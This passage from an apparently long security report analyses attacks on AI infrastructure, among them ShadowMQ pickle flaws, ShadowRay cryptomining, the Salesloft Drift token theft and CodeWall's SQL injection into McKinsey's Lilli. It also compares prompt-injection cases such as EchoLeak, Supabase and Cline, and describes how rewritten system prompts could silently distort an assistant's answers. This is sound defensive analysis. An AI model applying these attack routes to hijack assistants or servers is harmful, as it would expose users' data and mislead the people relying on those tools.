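Meta and Modular removed the cause of the vulnerability. Msgpack and JSON are formats for describing data, so an attacker who reaches the socket can send false values but can't use the format itself to run code.

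NVIDIA kept pickle and added an HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but an attacker who steals it, or breaks into another process that has it, can still send a harmful pickle.

vLLM's repair changed the least. The Hacker News (2025) describes the flaw as addressed but not fixed, because the vulnerable code was in the old engine and vLLM had only stopped using that engine by default. A user who switched back to it would bring back the flaw.

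### Who copied from whom

The best evidence of copying is in SGLang, another widely used inference server, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". According to Oligo Security, Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The developers wanted the other projects' designs and speed, but they also copied the insecure way of receiving messages.

The published evidence doesn't show that the flaw in Meta's software caused the others, although The Hacker News calls it their root cause. Researchers first found the pattern in Llama Stack, but developers may have used it elsewhere earlier. Oligo Security documents no copying from Meta to vLLM or NVIDIA. The vLLM and NVIDIA developers could have made the mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj` is a ready-made function and, as Oligo points out, documentation rarely warns about such risks.

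ShadowMQ seems to involve both copied code and developers independently choosing the same unsafe function. Anyone who fixes the original file can look for copies of it, but finding the independent uses requires searching every project for the function. In both cases, repairing one project left the others vulnerable, as with the MCP servers copied from Anthropic's samples.

### SGLang's repeated repairs

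In November 2025 Oligo Security reported that SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged the problem but only partly fixed it. Oligo also listed Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project, as still vulnerable. Neither flaw had a CVE number, so a company checking its software against public lists of flaws would not have found them.

During 2026, researchers kept finding places where SGLang loaded pickles from strangers. CERT/CC published four notices:

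| Notice published | Where SGLang loaded untrusted objects | Fix listed in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Two message sockets and a tool for replaying crash records | Version 0.5.10 |
| 18 May | The scheduler for image-capable models, and an optional feature for customising output | None |
| 16 July | A backup system for models spread over many processors | None |
| 30 July | Features for loading add-ons and new weights into a running server | None |

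Most of these features are optional, so not every SGLang server had every flaw. One of the March flaws was easy to find. Orca Security received the credit for it, but Antiproof had independently reported the same open socket to the maintainers on 10 March, a day before Orca published its account. Two research teams found the flaw at almost the same time, so attackers probably could have found it too.

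SGLang responded in March, when a developer, zwang86 (2026), proposed a filter in the form of a "safe" loading function and added a warning about pickle to the project's contributor guide. A reviewer welcomed the change but asked for measurements showing that it wouldn't slow the server down.

This kind of filter can work from a list of forbidden functions, but an attacker then needs to find only one dangerous function that isn't on the list. By the end of July, CERT/CC had reported that someone without a login could get a harmful pickle past SGLang's incomplete list and run commands on the server.

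SGLang's maintainers have also begun the more thorough repair, replacing pickle with msgpack. However, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reports that in mid-July, 21 months after Meta replaced pickle in Llama Stack, SGLang still used pickle by default for messages between processes, and users had to turn it off themselves. The notice two weeks later describes the same default.

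The May notice, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), adds that the scheduler's socket accepted connections on all the machine's network interfaces by default. CERT/CC had contacted the maintainers on 2 April and received no answer in more than six weeks.

Other projects also combined an open socket with pickle. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes this flaw in KTransformers versions up to 0.5.3, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Rapid7 lists a very similar flaw in the KTransformers scheduler for versions up to 0.6.3. The developers have since fixed that second flaw.

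LMDeploy, a server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a less obvious version of the flaw. According to *CVE-2026-76850*, an attacker could send an ordinary web request that made LMDeploy connect to the attacker's machine, and LMDeploy's `recv_pyobj` call would unpickle whatever came back. Because LMDeploy opened the connection itself, closing the ZeroMQ port to outsiders would not prevent the attack if they could still reach the web interface and the operator had not set up access keys.

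### What an AI server offers an attacker

These flaws don't come from the model, so it is useful to compare an inference server with an ordinary web server that has the same flaw. An attacker can run programs on either one, and may find passwords and a way into the internal network. An inference server also has three things that an ordinary web server usually lacks.

One is the prompts, which include contracts, medical questions and source code that people paste into AI systems. The server has to process this text in readable form and may also store it. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) notes that many of these installations keep a database of recent prompts to save time.

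The model itself is also at risk. One of SGLang's July flaws let an attacker copy all the weights without running any code, by telling the server to send them as if to another machine in its group. This worked only if the operator had set no access keys (CERT/CC). The loss would be serious for a company that had trained a private model, but much less so for one running an unmodified Qwen or DeepSeek model, whose weights anyone can download.

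The third is computing power. AI servers use graphics processors (GPUs), which an attacker can use to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) puts the price of one NVIDIA A100 at $3 to $4 an hour on cloud services. At that rate, a machine with eight costs roughly $580 to $770 a day.

Sysdig adds that GPU machines often have broad permissions in a company's cloud account because they need to fetch models and training data. Those permissions are a matter of configuration, and an ordinary server with careless permissions would be as dangerous. So AI amplifies these flaws mainly because attackers who exploit them can reach more valuable things.

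### Exposed sockets

Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet by searching for the characteristic bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection begins. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in regular use. But many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and those bytes don't reveal whether a program will unpickle the next message. So the count doesn't measure how many servers had the ShadowMQ flaw, or how many of those servers attackers had broken into.

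The company recorded demonstrations of attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max but named no victims. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), which covers one of the SGLang flaws published in March 2026, includes a same-day CISA assessment that lists a working demonstration but no attacks.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a broader count by researchers at Mysterium VPN, who found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login gate. This count has similar limits, since some of the other endpoints may check an access key in another way, and Mysterium sells a product for keeping traffic private. Still, attackers have broken into large numbers of AI servers that their owners left open, as happened with Ray.

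### ShadowRay: a campaign with victims

Ray is an open-source framework for spreading AI work across a cluster of machines. It runs the jobs users send it, which can contain any program. By default, anyone who could reach Ray's job interface could submit a job without logging in.

This behaviour is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a flaw. They say Ray is meant only for a strictly controlled network, where everyone who can connect is trusted. Their argument is reasonable for a tool built to run its users' programs, but the advice protects only those who follow it. According to *CVE-2023-48022*, users of Ray 2.52.0 and later can choose to require a token.

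Researchers at Oligo Security saw attackers using the open interface in late 2023. In March 2024, they reported that attackers had compromised thousands of servers, mined cryptocurrency on them and stolen secrets. They called the campaign ShadowRay.

Lumelsky and Elbaz describe a second campaign, by different attackers, that they discovered in November 2025 and that may have started in September 2024:

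1. The attackers send a small job to many addresses. It tells the recipient to contact a server that the attackers monitor, so vulnerable machines identify themselves.
2. They send a larger job, which measures the cluster's processors and memory.
3. Ray's own scheduling feature runs the attackers' program on every machine in the cluster.
4. The program starts mining and checks for updates every 15 minutes. Compromised clusters also search for new victims.

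The attackers tried to use only about 60% of the available processing power and disguised their miner as a system program. Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the miner was using them. The attackers also removed rival miners, which suggests that several groups had found the same clusters. GitLab removed the account that distributed the malicious files on 5 November, but the attackers had a replacement on GitHub by the 10th.

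Mining was not the only harm. Wiz lists private models, training data, source code and cloud credentials among the things the attackers took.

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed by then, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. But elsewhere they give the increase as tenfold, which doesn't fit a starting point of a few thousand. They also acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and they could confirm only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

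Ray's developers, like those of the servers affected by ShadowMQ, relied on the network to keep strangers away from an interface that could run programs. ShadowRay didn't involve pickle or ZeroMQ, but the attacks on Ray show what can happen when the network lets strangers in.

### From advisory to attack in hours

In 2026, attackers began trying to exploit some flaws in AI software within a day of their publication. Langflow is a tool for building AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen. One of its web interfaces let visitors supply a workflow without logging in, and Langflow ran any Python code the workflow contained.

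The advisory for this flaw appeared on GitHub on 17 March 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack reached one of the company's honeypots 20 hours later, although nobody had published working attack code. The earliest attackers only checked whether they could exploit the flaw. Within another five hours, someone was collecting the access keys and database passwords that a Langflow server typically holds.

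These attempts hit honeypots, so they had no victims. But on 25 March CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. CISA had added an earlier Langflow flaw in May 2025, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that it added another in August 2026.

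A flaw in LMDeploy followed in April. When a user gave a model an image's web address, LMDeploy fetched the address without checking where it led. The TicketOracle experiment had the same flaw, server-side request forgery, but LMDeploy fetched the image before the model saw anything, so even a very cautious model could not have refused the request.

An attacker reached Sysdig's honeypot 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main list. In eight minutes, the attacker tried to get cloud credentials from the machine, looked for databases and tested a command that can disconnect parts of an LMDeploy cluster. The advisory had been on LMDeploy's own project page since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig counts from the later listing because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search, but an attacker watching LMDeploy could have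 seen the earlier one.

A security vendor chose to publish these two cases, so they don't show how quickly attackers reach a typical AI server. The speed isn't unique to AI, either. Sysdig cites a project that tracks more than 83,000 flaws in all kinds of software and found that the median time to an attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. By the same account, companies take about 20 days to install a typical fix, which is far too slow for either Langflow or LMDeploy.

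Attackers also target the gateways that connect companies to models. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed installations of LiteLLM, which passes requests to different model providers. The attackers stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency, much as in the attacks on Ray.

### Code written by models

Developers may also copy insecure code through AI tools, without opening the project it came from. Oligo Security writes that tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common programming examples whether or not they are safe. A model could be expected to suggest `recv_pyobj`, since it is short and does what the developer asked. However, Oligo gives no measurements and traces none of the ShadowMQ flaws to a model, so this is a plausible explanation for future cases rather than a finding about ShadowMQ.

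Copies made this way would be harder to trace. Researchers followed the note at the top of SGLang's file from one vulnerable project to another. A model that reproduces the same few lines usually won't add such a note, and the developer who accepts them may not know that another project has had to remove them.

Attackers use models to write code too. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a model wrote parts of the second ShadowRay campaign's software, because the scripts contained the kind of explanatory comments and unnecessary messages that models often produce. This inference from style is fairly convincing. Sysdig argues that a detailed advisory now works as a prompt for generating an attack. Sysdig doesn't show that the LMDeploy attacker used a model, and the attack hardly required one, since it consisted mostly of ordinary image requests with different addresses.

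## Salesloft Drift and McKinsey's Lilli: attacks that needed no prompt injection

The attackers who mined cryptocurrency on Ray clusters did not have to manipulate a model, and neither did the outsiders in two cases who bypassed an AI service to reach business data. In August 2025, thieves used keys held by Drift, an AI chat product, to copy customer records from possibly hundreds of companies. In early 2026, a security firm found a way into the database behind Lilli, an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. That database also contained the assistant's instructions.

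### How one service acts in another

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, puts a chat window on its customers' websites. Many of those customers keep their sales contacts and support tickets in Salesforce, so Drift needed access to their Salesforce systems.

OAuth, a standard for connecting services, lets a customer connect Drift to Salesforce without giving Drift an administrator's password, which would let Drift do anything the administrator could. The administrator clicks "connect" in Drift, logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection. Salesforce then gives Drift an access token, a string of characters that Drift sends with each request. It also gives Drift a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The customer can cancel the tokens without changing the password.

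Such a token usually works for anyone who has it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop a thief, because the administrator already passed that check when approving the connection. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of internet addresses, but Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens from other addresses.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's security page, gives the first half of the attack. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the thefts, give the second:

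1. Between March and June 2025, the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows.
2. They entered the Amazon cloud environment where Drift ran and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections.
3. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to export records from customers' Salesforce systems.
4. They searched the exported text for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

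ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret. Drift's customers each had their own tokens, but Drift kept them in one cloud environment, so a single break-in could expose many customers.

In September 2025 CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or moved from there to Amazon's cloud. A later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, gives a partial explanation. The attackers used personal access tokens, which let a program act as a GitHub user, and stole secrets from the settings that programs read when they start. One of those secrets could have opened the Amazon environment, but the summary doesn't say so.

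One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, used Drift to let website visitors contact it. According to Cloudflare (2025), the attackers logged in to its Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August and spent parts of the next few days listing the available tables, counting records and checking how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

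Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim. The attackers had already taken everything they wanted, so cancelling the tokens only prevented further theft.

The support cases were valuable because customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into them. Cloudflare doesn't ask for such secrets, but it found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

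### How many organisations?

The usual figure of more than 700 victims comes from Google's threat intelligence team, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Some of these organisations may not have lost data. Google's own report gives no total.

TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* gives a higher count of about 760 Salesforce systems and 1.5 billion stolen records. A company can have more than one Salesforce system, so the two counts need not conflict. The number of records is also a poor measure of harm, because one support case containing a working password may matter more than a million business phone numbers.

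Several victims were security companies. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* names Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium.

Salesloft at first said that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which they used on 9 August to read email in a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic checked its systems on its own initiative, without having been warned, and found that its Salesforce system was untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts.

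### Would any integration have done as much harm?

The AI in Drift seems to have played no part in the theft. Larsen and colleagues describe the attackers querying Salesforce directly and mention no manipulation of the chatbot. They also found no flaw in Salesforce. If Drift had been a simple contact form that held the same tokens, the attackers could have taken the same records.

A later theft involving Gainsight, which makes customer-management software, supports this conclusion. Gainsight's Salesforce apps also held OAuth tokens, and Google's researchers believed attackers may have used the apps to reach more than 200 Salesforce systems, according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*. A member of the group behind the attack claimed to have broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Salesloft theft. If that is true, the damage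 from the Salesloft theft spread to another supplier's customers without involving a chatbot.

The AI could still have mattered indirectly. A chatbot that answers questions about a customer's account needs more data than a contact form, which gives companies a reason to approve broader access. None of the accounts of the breach measures this effect, and it doesn't seem to explain Cloudflare's case. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors get in touch, which hardly requires permission to read old support cases. That permission would have been just as dangerous in a product without AI.

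### The flaw in Lilli

McKinsey's consultants use Lilli, an AI platform the firm launched in 2023, to search its research, analyse documents and prepare client work. In March 2026, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published by CodeWall, described how CodeWall's AI agent had broken into Lilli's database. CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

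The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's software accepted requests from other programs. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those saved users' searches in the database.

The searches arrived in JSON, where every value has a field name. A search for "steel prices", for example, might arrive as the value of a field called "query". Lilli's developers had used placeholders for the values but inserted the field names, which placeholders can't protect, directly into the SQL command. An attacker could therefore write SQL in place of a field name.

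The database's error messages repeated the field names, which showed the agent that its text was reaching the SQL command. The agent used each error to adjust its next attempt, and after fifteen rounds it began receiving live data. It then combined this SQL injection flaw with a missing access check to read individual employees' search histories.

Lilli had been in use for more than two years, and CodeWall says McKinsey's own scanners had missed the problem. CodeWall also tried ZAP, a widely used free scanner, which didn't find it either. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a critical review of the claims, says the scanners likely missed it because most testing tools concentrate on the values in a request and ignore the field names.

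Price told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and cost $20 in model usage. According to the review, the two-hour figure is doubtful because extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow. Even if the break-in took much longer, an attacker could easily afford the model usage.

### Why writing to the prompts matters more than reading a table

CodeWall says the flaw also let an attacker change the database, which contained Lilli's system prompts. System prompts are instructions an application gives the model with each user's question. Lilli's prompts specified how it should answer, how it should cite sources and what it should refuse.

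An attacker who rewrites a system prompt can influence every later answer until the company notices, whereas reading a table reveals only what it contains at that moment. The next time an employee asked a question, Lilli would fetch the altered instructions and send them to the model as if McKinsey's developers had written them. Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month, so one change could reach thousands of consultants.

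A model that resists prompt injection well would offer little protection, because it would treat the altered instructions as the developers' own. The forged system messages that Kaya and colleagues tested had the same advantage, but each affected only the attacker's own conversation, while a change in Lilli's database could affect everyone's.

An attacker could, for example, tell the assistant to leave a competitor out of its market comparisons. Each answer might look reasonable, and consultants would have little reason to suspect a tool their own firm provides. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could alter financial models and risk assessments in a similar way. It also suggests that altered prompts could make Lilli include confidential information in its answers, but an outsider would see it only if an employee copied it into something they sent out.

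Some of the other dangers depend on how McKinsey built Lilli. CodeWall writes that new prompts could make the assistant ignore access controls. That would work if only the prompt restricted which documents an employee may see, but not if a separate program checked permissions before fetching a document.

CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". The critical review calls this too absolute, since a company may log database changes or keep earlier versions of its settings. But a change made through the database would still bypass the review that developers normally do before releasing code.

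Altered instructions have already affected another AI product, OpenAI's Codex. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a package that permanently rewrote the agent's trusted instructions to make it show adverts.

### What CodeWall reached and what it could have reached

CodeWall reports very large numbers but doesn't always say whether its agent opened the records, counted them or inferred that they were within reach.

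| CodeWall's figure | What CodeWall says was possible | What is uncertain or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages | Reading them without a login | How many messages the agent opened |
| 728,000 files | Seeing their names and download addresses | A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and "never at risk" |
| 57,000 user accounts | Reading the account records | Whom the accounts belong to, since CodeWall puts McKinsey's staff at about 43,000 |
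| 3.68 million pieces of documents | Reading the material Lilli searches | How much of the text the agent retrieved |
| 95 model configurations | Reading them, and rewriting the system prompts | Whether the agent had permission to change them |

CodeWall says the agent retrieved some live data, including an employee identifier and search histories, but reports no changes to any prompt. The vulnerable endpoint saved searches, so its database account must have been able to add records to at least one table. Changing the prompts would also have required permission to update the table that contained them. CodeWall says the agent had "full read and write access", but it published no evidence of the account's permissions.

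McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence" that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

This reply covers only client information, so it doesn't contradict CodeWall's claim to have read employees' search histories. It also leaves open whether an attacker could have rewritten the prompts. Both accounts can be true if the agent counted millions of messages but opened few or none that discussed clients. That would fit CodeWall's statement that it kept its access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws.

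CodeWall's figures deserve some credence. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended the blog post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, though that doesn't mean it confirmed them. The flaw itself is well established because McKinsey acknowledged it. The claim that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts is plausible, but CodeWall is the only source for it.

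The Lilli case was a security test with no known victims, but CodeWall ran it on a live system without arranging it with McKinsey first. Price argues that McKinsey's public policy for reporting flaws amounted to permission. The critical review replies that such a policy doesn't authorise anyone to explore a production database, and that nobody has confirmed whether the policy covered Lilli.

D'Angelo concludes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the AI changed the consequences of the break-in but not how it happened. This is fair, because the same SQL injection in an ordinary document library would have exposed documents, and an attacker with write access could have falsified them one by one. In Lilli, if CodeWall is right about write access, changing a few instructions might have been enough to distort answers about any document, so the AI amplified the flaw.

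### Reaching an agent through the systems beneath it

In June 2026 Zur Ulianitzky of the security company XM Cyber argued that attackers can use a company's older infrastructure to take over its AI agents. The Hacker News published the article as a contribution from a business partner. Ulianitzky points out that agents depend on existing storage, login systems and permissions, and a weakness in any of these can let an attacker in.

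The article illustrates this with an attack path that XM Cyber modelled in a real company's network. The path starts at a public Apache Tomcat web server that hasn't been patched for a flaw published in March 2025. An attacker who exploits the flaw can take login details from the server's memory and use them to enter Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. A mistake in Active Directory's settings then lets the attacker impersonate a developer and get into that developer's computer, which contains keys to the company's Amazon cloud account. With those keys, the attacker can read a storage area containing customer records exported from Salesforce. The company's AI assistant for customer support staff uses the same records.

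Each step is plausible, but Ulianitzky goes too far in concluding that the attacker now controls what the assistant reads, trusts and tells its users. The steps only let the attacker read the records, and changing the assistant's answers would require changing the records or the assistant's instructions. The developer's keys might allow that, since the developer also used them to manage the assistant's cloud resources, but the article doesn't show that they do. It does show a theft of customer data, to which the AI contributed because the company had made this copy of the records for the assistant.

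The Drift breach is evidence that attackers can get what they want without touching the model, but the attackers stole the chatbot's credentials rather than hijacking an agent. They also moved in the opposite direction from Ulianitzky's attacker, going through the AI product's supplier to reach customers' older business systems. A company could have lost its Salesforce records even if all its own servers were up to date.

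Lilli comes closer to Ulianitzky's claim because someone who could change its prompts would control what it told users. However, CodeWall got in through a very old type of flaw in Lilli's own software. That software was less than three years old, so replacing outdated servers would not have removed the flaw. Neither case involved an unpatched web server or a mistake in Active Directory, the weaknesses in XM Cyber's example.

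Ulianitzky also cites a survey in which 76% of organisations that gave AI systems too much access reported incidents, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what was necessary. Excessive access probably increases the risk, as the other cases suggest. But organisations that carefully restrict their AI systems may be more careful about security in general, so we can't attribute the whole difference to permissions.

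The article recommends the kind of software XM Cyber sells, which traces such attack paths, but it is right that safeguards on the model can't close these routes. A filter for malicious prompts would not have stopped the Drift attack, because the thieves never sent the chatbot a message. In Lilli, a filter that checked employees' questions would have missed a change to the system prompt.

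## What the cases share and where they differ

The attack on Cline probably needed prompt injection, but those on Drift and Lilli did not. The table compares these and the other main cases. "Without the AI" refers to the same flaw in similar software with no model attached. "None known" means that no victim appears in the accounts of the case.

| Case | Old weakness | What the AI process added | Prompt injection needed? | Attacker without the AI | Attacker with the AI | Victims |
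|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TicketOracle | Internal pages that trust any request from their own server | A tool that fetches any address | Yes | Post a review | Read user records, delete events | None (test site) |
| EchoLeak | A trusted service that fetches outside addresses | An assistant that reads outsiders' email alongside internal files | Yes | Send an email | Receive internal data without a click | None known |
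| SearchLeak | A timing bug and a trusted image search | A search that follows instructions in a link | Yes | Show the victim some search results | Search the victim's mail and files and receive the text | None known |
| AgentForger | A link that submits a request by itself | A builder that gives new agents the user's connections | Yes | Usually forge one request | Run an agent in the victim's accounts | None known |
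| Supabase demonstration | A login exempt from access rules | An agent that reads tickets with that login | Yes | File a ticket | Read private tokens | None known |
| aws-mcp-server | Command injection | A model that passes outsiders' text to a local program | Yes | Nothing, for lack of a connection | Run commands on a developer's computer | None known |
| IDEsaster and Kiro | Editor settings that start programs or contact websites | An agent that edits those settings | Yes | Persuade a developer to trust a harmful project | Change a project the developer already trusts | None known |
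| Friendly Fire | Projects that tell readers to run a script | An agent that runs code while checking it | Yes | Persuade a person to run the script | Have the agent run it without asking | None (test) |
| Cline | A shared build cache and a broad publishing token | An agent that runs commands for strangers | Yes, most likely | Open an issue | Publish an unauthorised release | Yes |
| llms.txt guides | Package and domain names that nobody owns | Agents that install software within seconds | No | Wait for a person to follow the directions | Run code on large companies' systems | One malware case reported |
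| ServiceNow | One secret for every customer, identity by email address | An agent that can create any record | No | Message the support desk in an administrator's name | Create an administrator account | None known |
| Dialogflow CX | Programs that share one writable environment | Chatbots that customers confide in | No | Run code beside other programs | Read chats and ask customers for passwords | None known |
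| Meta Muse | Browser and operating-system bugs | Chats, memories and logins on one machine | No | Take over a machine | Also reach the user's connected accounts | None known |
| ShadowMQ | Loading Python objects from strangers | Prompts, model weights and GPUs | No | Run programs on a server | The same, on a more valuable server | None known |
| Ray | A job interface without a login | GPUs and private models | No | Run programs on a cluster | Also steal models and mine on GPUs | Yes |
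| Salesloft Drift | Stolen access tokens | Nothing evident | No | Copy customers' records | The same | Yes |
| Lilli | SQL injection | The model's instructions, in the same database | No | Read and perhaps alter documents | Perhaps alter every answer | None known |

Nine of the 17 attacks needed prompt injection. Three of the 17 have confirmed victims, and only one of those, Cline, involved prompt injection. These are well-documented cases and not a random sample, so the proportions can't show how common each kind of attack is.

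### Five ways an AI process amplifies a flaw

Sometimes the model can contact something the attacker can't. This gain in *reach* is clearest in aws-mcp-server, which ran on a developer's own computer and accepted no outside connections. TicketOracle provides better measurements of the same effect, but its designers added the flaw on purpose.

The model may also act with someone else's permissions, which gives the attacker *authority*. The Supabase demonstration is the best example, because the agent could read a table that was closed to the human support workers. Natanzi and Tang point out more generally that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

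Plain language can amplify a vulnerability by replacing technical skill, but the evidence for this kind of amplification is weaker than for the others. The best example is ServiceNow's agent, which took orders in ordinary English, but a specialist had to find the hidden topic that started it. TrendAI needed several drafts of its encryption ticket. In these cases, plain language saved work mainly at the last step.

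Planted text can also take effect later, which is called *persistence*. EchoLeak's email could sit unopened until an employee asked Copilot a suitable question. A change to Lilli's instructions, if an attacker could make one, might have lasted longer and affected more people.

Attackers can chain minor flaws into a working attack. SearchLeak is the best example, because its three flaws were nearly harmless alone. The attacker in the Cline case also used a chain, but a similar one worked elsewhere without any AI.

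The available evidence shows no amplification in Drift. ShadowMQ, Ray, Muse and Dialogflow CX also fit none of the five descriptions well. In those four cases, using an AI process mostly meant that the flaw exposed more valuable things, such as private conversations or expensive processors. This still counts as amplification, because the attacker can do more with the same flaw, but a hospital's database exposed by that flaw would have a similar effect.

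### Why connections compound

*AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* (RK, 2026) argues that the weak point is usually the workflow, in which an agent reads from some systems and acts on others, and rarely the model. The possible combinations of these systems grow quickly, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a support agent reads from six sources: tickets, email, staff chat, shared documents, product reviews and web pages. It can act on five systems, which are the ticket system, the customer database, outgoing email, a calendar and a refund tool. An instruction planted in any source might lead to an action in any system, so there are up to

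6 × 5 = 30

routes from a source to a system. A seventh source adds five more routes, one for each system, and makes 35. If the company then connects a sixth system, that adds seven, for a total of 42. The more an agent is already connected to, the more routes the next connection adds.

This number counts all possible routes, some of which may not be exploitable. For example, outsiders may be unable to write in the staff chat, and the refund tool may reject anything above a small sum. The number also doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and a low number doesn't prove that a system is safe, since the Supabase attack needed only tickets and one database.

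The count can also be too low when agents work together. In RK's example, a model summarises an untrusted document for a second agent, which can change a live system. If the second agent reads only summaries and acts on five systems, it seems to have five routes. But if a planted instruction survives the summarising, all six original sources still lead to all five systems, and the count is 30 again.

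### Inherited or new?

Security writers disagree about whether AI agents create new risks or inherit existing ones. Cosgrove (2026) takes the second position in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. The opposing view is that prompt injection is a new flaw with no complete cure. Each position combines several claims, and some fit the cases better than others.

The inheritance view is based on the claim that the weaknesses existed before the agents. Centric Consulting describes permissions that companies copy from one employee to the next and files that people share "temporarily" and never review. Supabase's exempt login and the overshared files that Copilot can search fit this description. Many of the flaws, though, were new instances of old kinds of mistakes. ServiceNow created its careless bot settings for the AI product, and Copilot's timing bug was in new code.

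The next claim, that agents add nothing of their own, fits only Drift, the one case in the table where the attacker's position is the same with and without the AI. The claim is also stronger than what supporters of the inheritance view hold. Centric Consulting writes that agents remove the friction that kept sensitive information buried, and according to the summary line of Cosgrove's article, agents "amplify existing risks".

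RK adds that a more capable, better-aligned model would not fix the problems, because they are in the software around the model. That is true of Drift, ShadowMQ and most of the other cases that needed no prompt injection, but not of TicketOracle, where the choice of model largely determined whether the attacks worked. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, makes the more careful claim that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than a stronger one under tight limits, and nothing in the table contradicts this.

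The main claim on the other side is that prompt injection is a new kind of flaw. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) and the NCSC both trace it to the missing boundary between instructions and data. The cases support the claim, since older mail and ticket software would only have stored and displayed the texts used in EchoLeak and the Supabase demonstration. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* notes that prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427, in the public catalogue of software weaknesses, but this is much weaker evidence because SQL injection and cross-site scripting have entries too.

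The cases don't show whether the flaw can be fixed completely, because other routes may remain open after a vendor closes one. The NCSC and Pant and colleagues make fairly strong arguments for this claim.

The weakest claim on this side is that one new flaw explains why agents are insecure. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents four research attacks from July 2026 as examples of the same flaw. One of them, by Manifold Security, targeted Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether a person had clicked. Another extension could fake the click with six lines of code. This is a missing check on where a request came from, much like the one at ServiceNow, and the attacker didn't have to write any instructions for the model.

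Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides are describing different steps of an attack. In the nine cases with prompt injection, the new flaw let the attacker give the model instructions, and the inherited permissions and flaws determined what those instructions could achieve. The view that the vulnerabilities are only inherited is therefore false for those nine. Friendly Fire is especially hard to explain on that view, because it worked on a standard installation with no added connectors. Drift and Ray, two of the three cases with confirmed victims, are similarly hard to explain on the opposite view.

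### How much of this do criminals do?

Most of the prompt injection cases in the table come from research. In 2026, several teams looked for real attempts, mainly on public web pages, in criminal forums and in investigations of break-ins.

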